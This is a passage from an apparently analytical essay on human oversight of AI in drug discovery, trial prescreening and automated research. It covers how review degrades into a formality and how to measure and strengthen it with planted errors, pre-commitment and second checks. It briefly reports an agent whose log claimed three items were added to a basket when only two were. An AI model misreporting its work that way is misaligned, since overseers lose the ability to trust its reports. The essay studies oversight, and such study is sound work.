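- Two medicinal chemists rated the final molecules without knowing how the participants had made them. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average was 0.73 with MolecularCanvas and 0.58 with the other tools.
- The program's logs showed that 95% of the edit lists were usable, that 57% of the resulting molecules passed the checks for validity and duplicates, and that 91% of those respected the chemist's marks.

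The blind ratings are the strongest evidence because they do not depend on whether the participants enjoyed the program. However, the two chemists judged the designs on plausibility, and nobody made or tested the molecules.

The logs show that about one in eleven of the molecules that passed the checks still broke a mark, so an instruction like "keep this ring" is usually followed but not guaranteed. The red label should alert a chemist who looks for it. The program does not score the overall goal, such as lower toxicity, because Dong and colleagues found no reliable way to measure it. A molecule could therefore have every requirement in green and still be more toxic than the one it replaced.

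The program also keeps every version of a molecule, and seven participants went back to earlier versions to try other changes. Researchers can therefore easily undo a bad correction, which is much harder once a program has retrained itself on it.

### Choosing the next experiment

Laboratories can test only a small share of what a program suggests, so somebody has to choose what to test. In *Collaborative Intelligence in Sequential Experiments* (He, Hua and colleagues, 2024), an expert makes this choice and may override the program's recommendations. The test results then become training data for the next round.

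The researchers tried this on a pool of 14,000 peptides, in 50 rounds of 50 tests each. In every round, the program produced two lists. One contained the 50 peptides that looked most likely to have all the desired properties. The other contained the 50 whose predictions were least certain for lack of data, because testing those should improve the program most. The expert saw the predictions and their uncertainties, then chose any 50 peptides from the two lists and was free to ignore the ranking.

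Other scientists had already tested all 14,000 peptides, so the study involved no new laboratory work. The researchers revealed the existing results as the expert made her choices.

One task was to find the 148 peptides in a pool that act against cancer, bacteria and fungi. With 2,500 tests, the expert and the program together found 74 on average, while the best fully automatic method found 42. Only 33 peptides in the pool had six desired properties, and the averages for those were 19 and about 12. He et al. say that their method at least doubles the efficiency of the alternatives, but by their own hit rates it found 1.6 to 1.8 times as many peptides as the best automatic method, which is still a large gain.

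They also tried different arrangements of expert and program for the first of these tasks. The expert alone did better than the program alone, and together they did about 50% better. When the researchers hid the predictions and uncertainties, performance fell by more than 40%, to slightly above the expert's level. Results were also much worse when the expert chose 100 peptides first and the program picked 50 of those than when the program went first. This makes sense, because a person can't search through 14,000 peptides but can read a list of 100 with some care.

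Another experiment tested how much the person needs to know. A volunteer with little knowledge of peptides took the expert's place, and the researchers showed her the correct answer for 25%, 75% or 100% of the peptides, without telling her the percentage. She found about 30%, 60% and 80% of the targets. With a quarter of the answers, she did no better than the program alone, because she rarely had a good reason to override it.

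The main results depend on a single expert. She may have recognised some peptides, as He and colleagues acknowledge, since scientists had already studied all of them. She also worked with the same pool many times. The 20 repetitions of each experiment show how much the results vary with the starting data, but not how much they would vary from one expert to another.

### Supplying a missing fact

In clinical research, staff may help a program more by supplying missing facts than by giving opinions. Kern cites earlier studies in which 20% to 25% of patients could not be classified at prescreening because their records were incomplete or unclear. Most matching systems refer these patients to staff but do not receive the information the staff find.

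TrialTriage, Kern's prescreening program, emails the investigator a list of ambiguous patients and the information missing for each. When the investigator replies, a language model decides whether the reply contains anything useful and extracts the new values. Fixed rules then classify the patient again. If the investigator doesn't reply within 24 hours, the program sends a reminder, and after 48 hours it refers the patient for manual review.

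Kern tested the program on 90 invented patients. After Kern corrected the rule that did not recognise "pancreatic cancer", the program's classifications matched the answer key for all 90. Five experienced clinicians who reviewed 30 of the cases were right 96.7% of the time and took about ten minutes, compared with about two for the program. But Kern used the same seven criteria to write the rules and to generate the patients with language models. The perfect score therefore shows that the program applies its rules correctly, but is weak evidence of how it would perform on real hospital records, which are longer and messier.

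The test of the email exchange was much smaller, with six patients and Kern playing the investigator. For four patients, Kern supplied the missing information, and the program reclassified them as eligible. For the other two, Kern replied with something like "I don't have that information", and they stayed ambiguous. None of the replies contained a disqualifying value, so the test did not check whether the program would exclude a patient because of a reply. It also could not show how quickly a busy investigator would answer.

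Even so, this is a good use of a person's time, because the investigator's reply contains evidence the program did not have. The weakness is that the program sends a question only when it detects a gap. In the heart failure example, it would have sent an email only if it had counted the unread scan as missing information.

### Is steering the same as control?

A person who corrects a system in every round has more influence than someone who only signs off at the end. Chemist 3 and the peptide expert both got better results than the programs did without them. But a person can correct the system in every round and still miss where it is going wrong.

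A chemist who reviews a program's predictions may share its errors. To help chemists judge each molecule, Nahal and colleagues showed them the most similar active compounds from the predictor's training data and highlighted the parts of the molecule that had raised or lowered the prediction. Chemist 3 relied on known active compounds to judge the new ones. This is sensible, but the training set had only 240 compounds, built on just two basic frameworks. If an active molecule looked unlike any of them, the predictor and a chemist who relied on those examples could both dismiss it.

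Refinement can also teach a system a person's biases. Sundin and colleagues assume that a chemist's answers are right on average, and concede that real feedback probably contains biases. Random mistakes tend to cancel out over 200 answers, but consistent ones add up. If a chemist always rejects molecules with large rings, the generator will produce fewer and fewer of them, until the chemist no longer sees any and cannot find out that some would have worked.

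The same thing could happen to patients. If a prescreening program learned from the corrections of a coordinator who tends to reject patients who need an interpreter, it would begin to rank such patients lower, including those the coordinator has never considered. If the vendor shared the update, other hospitals would get the same ranking. TrialTriage avoids this because a reply changes only one patient's classification, not the rules. A hospital could adopt a similar policy, in which a corrected fact takes effect at once but a second person reviews any correction that changes how the program treats other patients.

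The person may also have too few options. Even when the researchers showed the volunteer every correct answer, she found only about 80% of the target peptides. He and colleagues give two reasons: she did not know that she had all the answers, and she could choose only from the program's lists, so she could not pick a peptide they left out even if she would have recognised it. A laboratory could reserve a small share of its tests, such as five of every 50, for candidates that the expert finds without the program. Those tests would also show what kinds of candidates the lists leave out.

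### Counting the errors people catch

User satisfaction is a poor measure of control. All three of Nahal's chemists found the program easy to use and had a good experience, including the two who had misunderstood what they were being asked. Dong and colleagues went further by having experts rate the final molecules, but they did not record how many bad suggestions the participants recognised as bad.

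A better test would be for researchers to plant errors and count how many the person removes. They could train a predictor on data that make one common chemical group look beneficial when it is not. A chemist unaware of the fault would then give the usual 150 answers, and the researchers would check whether the predictor still rated that group as beneficial. Faulty predictions that the chemist confirmed would indicate automation bias.

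The researchers would also have to count the good molecules that the feedback removed, since a chemist could remove every planted error by rejecting everything. They would need several chemists, because the three in Nahal's study had such different effects. Comparing the results with a run that used the same number of random answers would show how much of the improvement came from the chemists' knowledge.

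To find the source of an error, researchers need a record of each correction and of what the program did with it. *Virtual Laboratories* (Sevilla-Salcedo, Tiihonen and colleagues, 2025) describes VAILabs, software that runs research workflows and logs every step, including manual decisions. With a log like this, a team could trace a bad molecule back to the chemist's answer that led to it, and find out whether that answer was wrong or the program had attributed a correct answer to the wrong cause.

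For TrialTriage, Kern suggests measuring how quickly investigators reply and how good their information is. Both measures are useful, but they cover only the patients the program sends questions about. A hospital could also add a few test records that look complete but contain a wrong value, such as another patient's blood result. The program would send no question about these, so the investigator could catch the error only when approving the final lists.

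## When does human review become a formality, and what prevents it?

Inserting known errors into a program's outputs would show how many of its mistakes a reviewer catches. But reviewers also reject correct outputs, and as a program improves, there are fewer mistakes to catch and more correct outputs to reject. A careful reviewer who improves decisions with one version of a program can therefore make them worse with the next.

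### Review can add errors

Take a yes-or-no decision, such as whether a patient meets a trial's criteria. Let *e* be the share of cases the AI gets wrong, *c* the share of those errors that the reviewer catches, and *f* the share of correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly overrides. Review reduces the number of errors only if it removes more than it adds:

*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *f*

Suppose a reviewer catches 60% of errors and wrongly overrides 3% of correct outputs. The table follows 1,000 decisions by each of two programs. (All the numbers are illustrative.)

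| | Program wrong 5% of the time | Program wrong 2% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Errors before review | 50 | 20 |
| Errors the reviewer catches | 30 | 12 |
| Correct outputs the reviewer wrongly overrides | 28.5 | 29.4 |
| Errors after review | 48.5 | 37.4 |

The reviewer barely reduces the first program's errors and nearly doubles the second's. With this reviewer, the break-even error rate is *f* / (*c* + *f*), or about 4.8%. Below that rate, the hospital would make fewer errors if review were a formality and the reviewer signed everything unread. The second program's errors, for example, would stay at 20 after 1,000 signatures.

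Some errors do more harm than others, however. Suppose the program's errors put patients with weak hearts into a trial of a drug that damages the heart, while the reviewer's errors keep suitable patients out. Catching 12 of the first kind may well be worth adding 29.4 of the second. With these numbers, review does more good than harm if a caught error is more than about 2.5 times as serious as an added one.

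A reviewer who has seen no mistakes for a week will probably read less carefully, so *c* may fall as the program gets better. Growing trust might also lower *f*. A hospital can't work out the net effect without measuring both.

### When the system outscores its reviewer

MAI-DxO, a diagnostic system from Microsoft, is an example of AI that outperforms the doctors who might review it. Microsoft published its study in *Science* on 22 October 2026, alongside Microsoft AI's announcement, *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). The study's test, SDBench, first appeared in a preprint, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025). It presents 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* as step-by-step encounters. At each step, the doctor or program can ask a question, order a test or settle on a diagnosis.

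EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO found the expected diagnosis in 83% of the benchmark's complex cases. Physicians found it in 36% with textbooks and online references, and in 22% without them. On a separate set of more typical emergency department cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

The preprint described the system as four times as accurate as experienced physicians, who scored 20%. The later comparison is fairer because doctors do look things up. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) reports that the system was more than twice as accurate as general physicians, which is still a very large advantage.

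If those physicians reviewed MAI-DxO's diagnoses and always substituted their own, accuracy on the difficult cases would fall from 83% to 36%. They would presumably override it less often, but a physician who senses a mistake must still find the right diagnosis among many possibilities. Because the system is wrong 17% of the time, a physician who wrongly overrode 5% of its correct diagnoses would have to correct more than 24% of its wrong ones to keep accuracy from falling. Few might manage this, because the cases the system gets wrong are probably hard for people too. A physician with doubts could do more good by ordering another test or calling a specialist.

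Simulated cases leave out much of what a doctor contributes. The simulated patient cannot look frightened or give a confused account, and doctors had already collected the facts in the published case. Cases that a journal selected for their difficulty are also weak evidence of how often the system would suspect a rare disease in someone with a minor complaint. As EconoTimes points out, Microsoft compared the system with individual physicians rather than teams of specialists, and the study did not measure treatment or patients' health. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026), a comment in *Nature Medicine*, says that AI matches or beats clinicians on selected reasoning tasks, but that most studies use simulated cases and do not establish safety in real care.

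Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, in which patients will interact with MAI-DxO and researchers will compare its assessments with those that physicians make independently. The study should show who is right when they disagree, but it won't show how physicians behave when they can already see the system's answer, and the effectiveness of human review depends on that.

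### Why reviewers miss errors

Automation bias, which misled some staff in Parikh's prescreening trial, is one cause of human review becoming a formality. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes a related cause, anchoring, in which people who see an AI's answer before forming their own are more likely to agree with it.

Reviewers can also err by relying on AI too little. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which people who overestimated their own skill did this. Such people would raise *f*, and their frequent overrides might make them look like the most conscientious reviewers.

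Human review can also become a formality because an AI agent produces plans, reasoning, database queries and intermediate results faster than anyone can read them. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, observed this effect in general web tasks. They had 12 employees of a large technology company supervise Magentic-UI, an agent that works in a web browser, on three tasks at once. The agent showed its plan, every action, summaries and screenshots, and the participants could step in at any time.

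One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Excluding attempts that ran out of time or hit technical faults, person and agent together got it wrong in 10 of 12 attempts. They also failed 5 of 10 attempts to list a website's tuna appetisers and 1 of 9 attempts to put a pizza in an online basket. In the pizza failure, the participant believed the agent's log, which recorded three items added, but the basket held only two. A trial coordinator who reads a program's summary of a patient instead of the patient's record can make the same mistake.

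Users who face one approval request after another also stop paying close attention to what they approve, which Mitchell and colleagues call "approval fatigue". Time pressure has a similar effect, even on reviewers who want to do the job properly, because they can't read carefully if the working day doesn't leave enough time.

Loss of skill takes longer to appear. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out the irony that automation takes over the routine work that keeps people competent, but leaves them the rare emergencies that demand the most competence. *Scientists might be reaffirming the relevance of human oversight as AI lands* (Leonel da Silva, Du and Eyal, 2026) applies this to automated laboratories. An experienced chemist may notice that a pipette feels wrong, or doubt a result because of how a reagent usually behaves. Young scientists who start work in a laboratory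 run by robots may never learn to spot such problems, and older ones may forget how.

That is an opinion piece, and much of the evidence that Mitchell and colleagues cite is also indirect. It includes developers' accounts of losing concentration and a study that found lower brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, which is weak evidence about pathologists. Still, a modest loss would matter. If the reviewer of the program that errs 5% of the time caught 50% of errors instead of 60%, 1,000 decisions would contain 53.5 errors after review, more than the 50 the program makes by itself.

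### A signature as proof of checking

Developers and regulators usually respond to agents' mistakes by asking for a human in the loop. Mitchell and colleagues argue that this makes the problems worse because "oversight degrades the overseer." The user has to do their own job with the agent while also watching it for errors. Because the agent does the work, the user gets less practice and loses track of the details. As agents become more capable, the user becomes less able to step in.

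They also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often treat a user's approval as a sign of success when they train or evaluate a system. If tired users approve whatever is fluent and easy to skim, training will favour that kind of output, which makes the next reviewer's job harder. A company that retrains a prescreening program on its coordinators' approvals could cause this unintentionally.

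One objection Mitchell and colleagues answer is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns documents for a person to judge, whereas an agent asks for permission to act in the middle of a long plan. The difference is real, but it does not show how far people's skills will decline or how well training could prevent that decline.

Another objection is that better-behaved systems will make oversight unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues respond that nobody has demonstrated such reliability and that current rules require oversight anyway. On accuracy alone, the objection is stronger than this reply suggests, because a reviewer can start to add errors well before a program is perfect. In the illustrative example, that happens once the program is right about 95% of the time. The reply is more convincing for agents with open-ended tasks, whose error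 rate nobody knows.

Ding and colleagues similarly found that AI systems that carry out research can look easier to check than they are. Most of the 24 systems they examined do computational AI research, and a few work in chemistry or materials science. Developers had released the code for 83% of the systems, but only 38% came with the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a particular run. A seed fixes a program's random choices, and a trace records what it did. With the code alone, a reader can see how the system is supposed to work but can't retrace how it reached a given claim. Ding and colleagues call this the verification gap.

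Some researchers argue that human review is often poorly specified. Teams commonly name a "human in the loop" as a safeguard without specifying what the person checks, what the person can see or how often the person is right. If the record contains only "accepted" or "rejected", nobody can later tell a careful approval from one given without checking. These findings come mainly from outside biomedicine, but the investigator's signature line on a trial site's eligibility form has the same weakness.

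A dispute in materials science shows how human review can go wrong. In 2023 the researchers behind A-Lab, an automated laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, reported making 41 new inorganic compounds in under three weeks. They put their names to the paper, and *Nature* published it. According to Leonel da Silva and colleagues, two outside chemists reanalysed the data and concluded that none of the compounds was truly new, and *Nature* later published a correction.

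Leonel da Silva and colleagues go on to praise a 2023 study by Szymanski and others in which, they say, human researchers rigorously checked the machine's candidates before claiming any discovery. This appears to be the A-Lab paper itself, which Ding and colleagues cite under the same name and year. If so, Leonel da Silva and colleagues took the presence of human experts as evidence of checking, even though their own article is about a failure to check.

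The person who signs also takes a personal risk. If a review done as a formality misses a problem, the person who signed is the obvious one to blame, as in Elish's moral crumple zones.

### Information, authority and time

Burugupalli and colleagues offer a usable test in VITAL, which counts oversight as effective only if the reviewer has enough information, authority and time to prevent or contain the harm. VITAL's risk score gives no credit for a reviewer's presence alone.

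To illustrate the need for information, they describe an agent that ranks hospitals as possible trial sites. One component correctly extracts the trial's requirements, and another correctly retrieves each hospital's past enrolment, but the hand-off between them omits how many patients each hospital can take now. The final ranking still looks sensible, so a manager who sees only the ranking has no reason to question it. In another example, an agent notices that a trial is enrolling too slowly but attributes the delay to the hospitals when the eligibility criteria are the cause.

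A checkpoint can also come too early. Approving an analysis plan gives a scientist no control over what the agent later does with it. An approval gate therefore works best just before an irreversible step, such as giving a first dose, with the earlier steps open to inspection. In prescreening, that step is removing a patient from the list, because the hospital is unlikely to reconsider that patient.

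Approval gates work better when there are few of them, since each additional request adds to approval fatigue. Mitchell and colleagues suggest letting an agent act freely within set limits and having it present related actions in a batch. Software can check anything that needs no judgement, such as whether a blood value is within range. This arrangement is supported more by reasoning about when a mistake can still be reversed than by experiments. Gates also don't address errors that involve no irreversible action. A wrong answer, like the one in the aquarium sum, can mislead a research team long before anyone reaches a gate.

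A reviewer's authority depends on the workplace as much as on the software. A coordinator may be able to stop enrolment in the software but have a manager who complains whenever anyone does. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that overseers not benefit from approving the output and that employers drop targets that reward speed over scrutiny. At a trial site, that would mean not paying or ranking coordinators by the number of patients they approve.

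### What to put in front of the reviewer

Reviewers need evidence, but more of it does not always help. In their second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested three kinds of summary by asking 12 people whether an agent's answers to finished tasks were right. People found the most errors with a summary built around the task's specification, fewer with a list of citations, and the fewest with a flowchart of the agent's steps. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent had followed a reasonable process.

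The researchers then built a display that shows the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, and tested it with another 12 people. Participants found errors 0.65 standard deviations faster, but their accuracy rose by only 0.18 standard deviations, which the researchers did not consider meaningful. When participants missed an error, they were 0.85 standard deviations more confident in the agent than people using the old display. These figures are rough with only 12 participants, but a company that judged the display by speed and user confidence would have called it a success.

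An experiment that Ding and colleagues cite seems to show the opposite. People gave feedback to a coding agent while seeing only its program's output, and the agent never completed a whole task. The faults were in the code, which the reviewers couldn't see. When the researchers made the code visible, the agent began to succeed. The two results are compatible if reviewers need to see the place where the fault is. A flowchart shows that the agent looked up ticket prices, but a reviewer needs the price list to find out that it used the wrong one.

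For prescreening, this suggests showing the sentence in the patient's record that supports each conclusion, with a link to the full document. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues also want the display to list what the agent searched for but didn't find and the sources it never opened. In the heart failure example, that list would have pointed the coordinator to the unread scan.

Written explanations are less dependable. Ding and colleagues report that explanations do not reliably help people tell good advice from bad, and that one exercise meant to expose a model's weaknesses made people rely on it less, whether its advice was good or bad. That would raise both *c* and *f*, which would not help if the program is usually right.

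Limiting the choice can work better. In a large study that Ding and colleagues describe, people choosing from a calibrated subset of options selected by an AI did better than either the people or the AI alone. For instance, an investigator might see three possible causes of a participant's symptoms instead of one. The right cause might not be among the three, so the hospital would need to know how often the program leaves it out.

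### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

A reviewer who records a judgement before seeing the AI's output cannot anchor on that output. Mitchell and colleagues call this pre-commitment and note that it also leaves a record of the reviewer's independent judgement, so an auditor can tell whether the reviewer agreed with the AI or simply deferred to it. The tumour board in Illinois benefited from a similar separation when clinicians and TrialGPT 2.0 searched for trials independently.

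The main drawback is that the person does the whole task, so the AI saves no time. Users may also dislike this approach. Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that people prefer systems that do less to prevent over-reliance.

Pre-commitment also leaves open what should happen when the two answers differ. If the person's answer always wins, the AI never changes the decision, and on cases like those in the MAI-DxO study, the hospital would get the physicians' 36% accuracy. Someone who has written down an answer may also defend it, which could increase wrong overrides. Disagreements should therefore prompt a search for more evidence, such as another test or the opinion of a second expert who doesn't know which answer came from the AI.

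A hospital could limit the drawback by hiding the AI's answer in one in ten cases, chosen at random. Coordinators would keep practising the full task, as Mitchell and colleagues recommend for preserving skill, and the hospital could track their unaided accuracy. If it fell, the hospital could rotate staff between assisted and unassisted work before the loss became serious.

### Testing the reviewer

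Planted errors, which Mitchell and colleagues call canaries, measure *c* directly. In a working hospital, a supervisor would have to remove any canaries the reviewer missed before they affected a patient. A reviewer who misses several in a row may need a break, a change of task or more training.

The test needs enough planted errors to estimate the reviewer's true detection rate precisely. If a reviewer catches 12 of 20, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%. With 120 of 200, the range narrows to about 53% to 67%. The planted errors also have to resemble real ones, because a reviewer who catches an impossible blood value might still miss a plausible value that belongs to another patient.

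Planting errors to test a reviewer can affect the result. If 20 planted errors join 20 real ones among 1,000 outputs, the reviewer meets twice as many errors as usual and may become more alert. The measured detection rate would then overstate how many errors the reviewer catches in ordinary weeks, but the added alertness could also be a reason to keep planting errors permanently.

Some signs of weak review are easy to record. Mitchell and colleagues propose watching for review times that fall while approval rates stay the same, disagreement that declines over a long shift, and reviewers who stop asking for more information when the stakes rise. They also warn that this is workplace surveillance, and that people who know their manager is timing them will adjust their times. For example, a coordinator can leave a record open for ten minutes without reading it.

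To learn about *f*, the hospital has to check the overrides. In the example with the program that has a 2% error rate, the reviewer makes about 41 overrides in 1,000 decisions, and about 29 of them are wrong. A second person could quickly re-examine all 41. Sampling the approvals finds far fewer errors, because only 8 of the remaining 959 are wrong and a random sample of 100 would contain fewer than one on average. The hospital still needs to sample some approvals, since nothing else reveals errors that everyone missed. It will find more of them if it also samples extra cases from risky groups, such as patients whose records contain scans.

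The second person could also decide whether each override takes effect. Suppose this person confirms 90% of the correct overrides and 20% of the mistaken ones. Together, the reviewers then remove 10.8 of the program's 20 errors and add 5.9, leaving 15.1, compared with 37.4 after the first reviewer alone. These percentages are also invented, and two colleagues with the same habits would do worse. But the second check takes little extra work, and it makes a harmful review useful even if the first reviewer is no more or less sceptical than before.

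### When there is too much to read

None of this helps if a system produces more than people can read. *AI Scientist Mission Control (AIMC)* (Pal and Mueller, 2026) gives the example of FARS, an automated system that writes research papers. Starting in February 2026, FARS ran for more than 417 hours and produced over 166 papers, or about one every two and a half hours. If a careful review of each paper took one working day, a single reviewer would need about eight months to review what the system wrote in two and a half weeks.

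Pal and Mueller's tool, AIMC, maps the whole collection of papers by topic, displays their review scores, extracts recurring criticisms from the reviews and shows how these change over time. A person can then choose which papers to read closely. In a case study of 103 FARS papers, the low-scoring ones more often had weak comparisons with existing methods, omitted related work and included too little statistical checking.

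Patterns like these are hard to see one paper at a time. Bhandari's client had the same difficulty when it approved manufacturing ratings one by one. Someone who finds a pattern can correct the system that causes it, which may prevent more errors than reading a few extra outputs.

However, AIMC relies on reviews from another AI system, PaperReview.ai, so its charts will not show faults that PaperReview.ai misses. The scores also separate the papers poorly, since about three-quarters fell between 5 and 6. Pal and Mueller present the tool as a way to direct human attention and do not claim that it validates results. Their case study shows what a user could notice, but not that users catch more errors. A company that adopted such a tool should still have people read some papers chosen at random.

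Physical tests can replace some of the reading that human reviewers do. Ding and colleagues rank ways of verifying a claim in eight tiers, with formal proof first, executable tests second and physical measurement third. Human expert judgement is sixth, and a model's opinion of its own work is last. A drug discovery team can often make a compound and measure whether it binds, so its chemists don't need to read the agent's reasoning about every molecule. They can spend that time checking whether the measurement answers the right question.

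Prescreening has no such test, but a hospital can still match the program's pace to what its staff can review. For example, it can release only as many proposed exclusions each day as the coordinator has time to check, and keep the other patients on the list until the coordinator gets to them.
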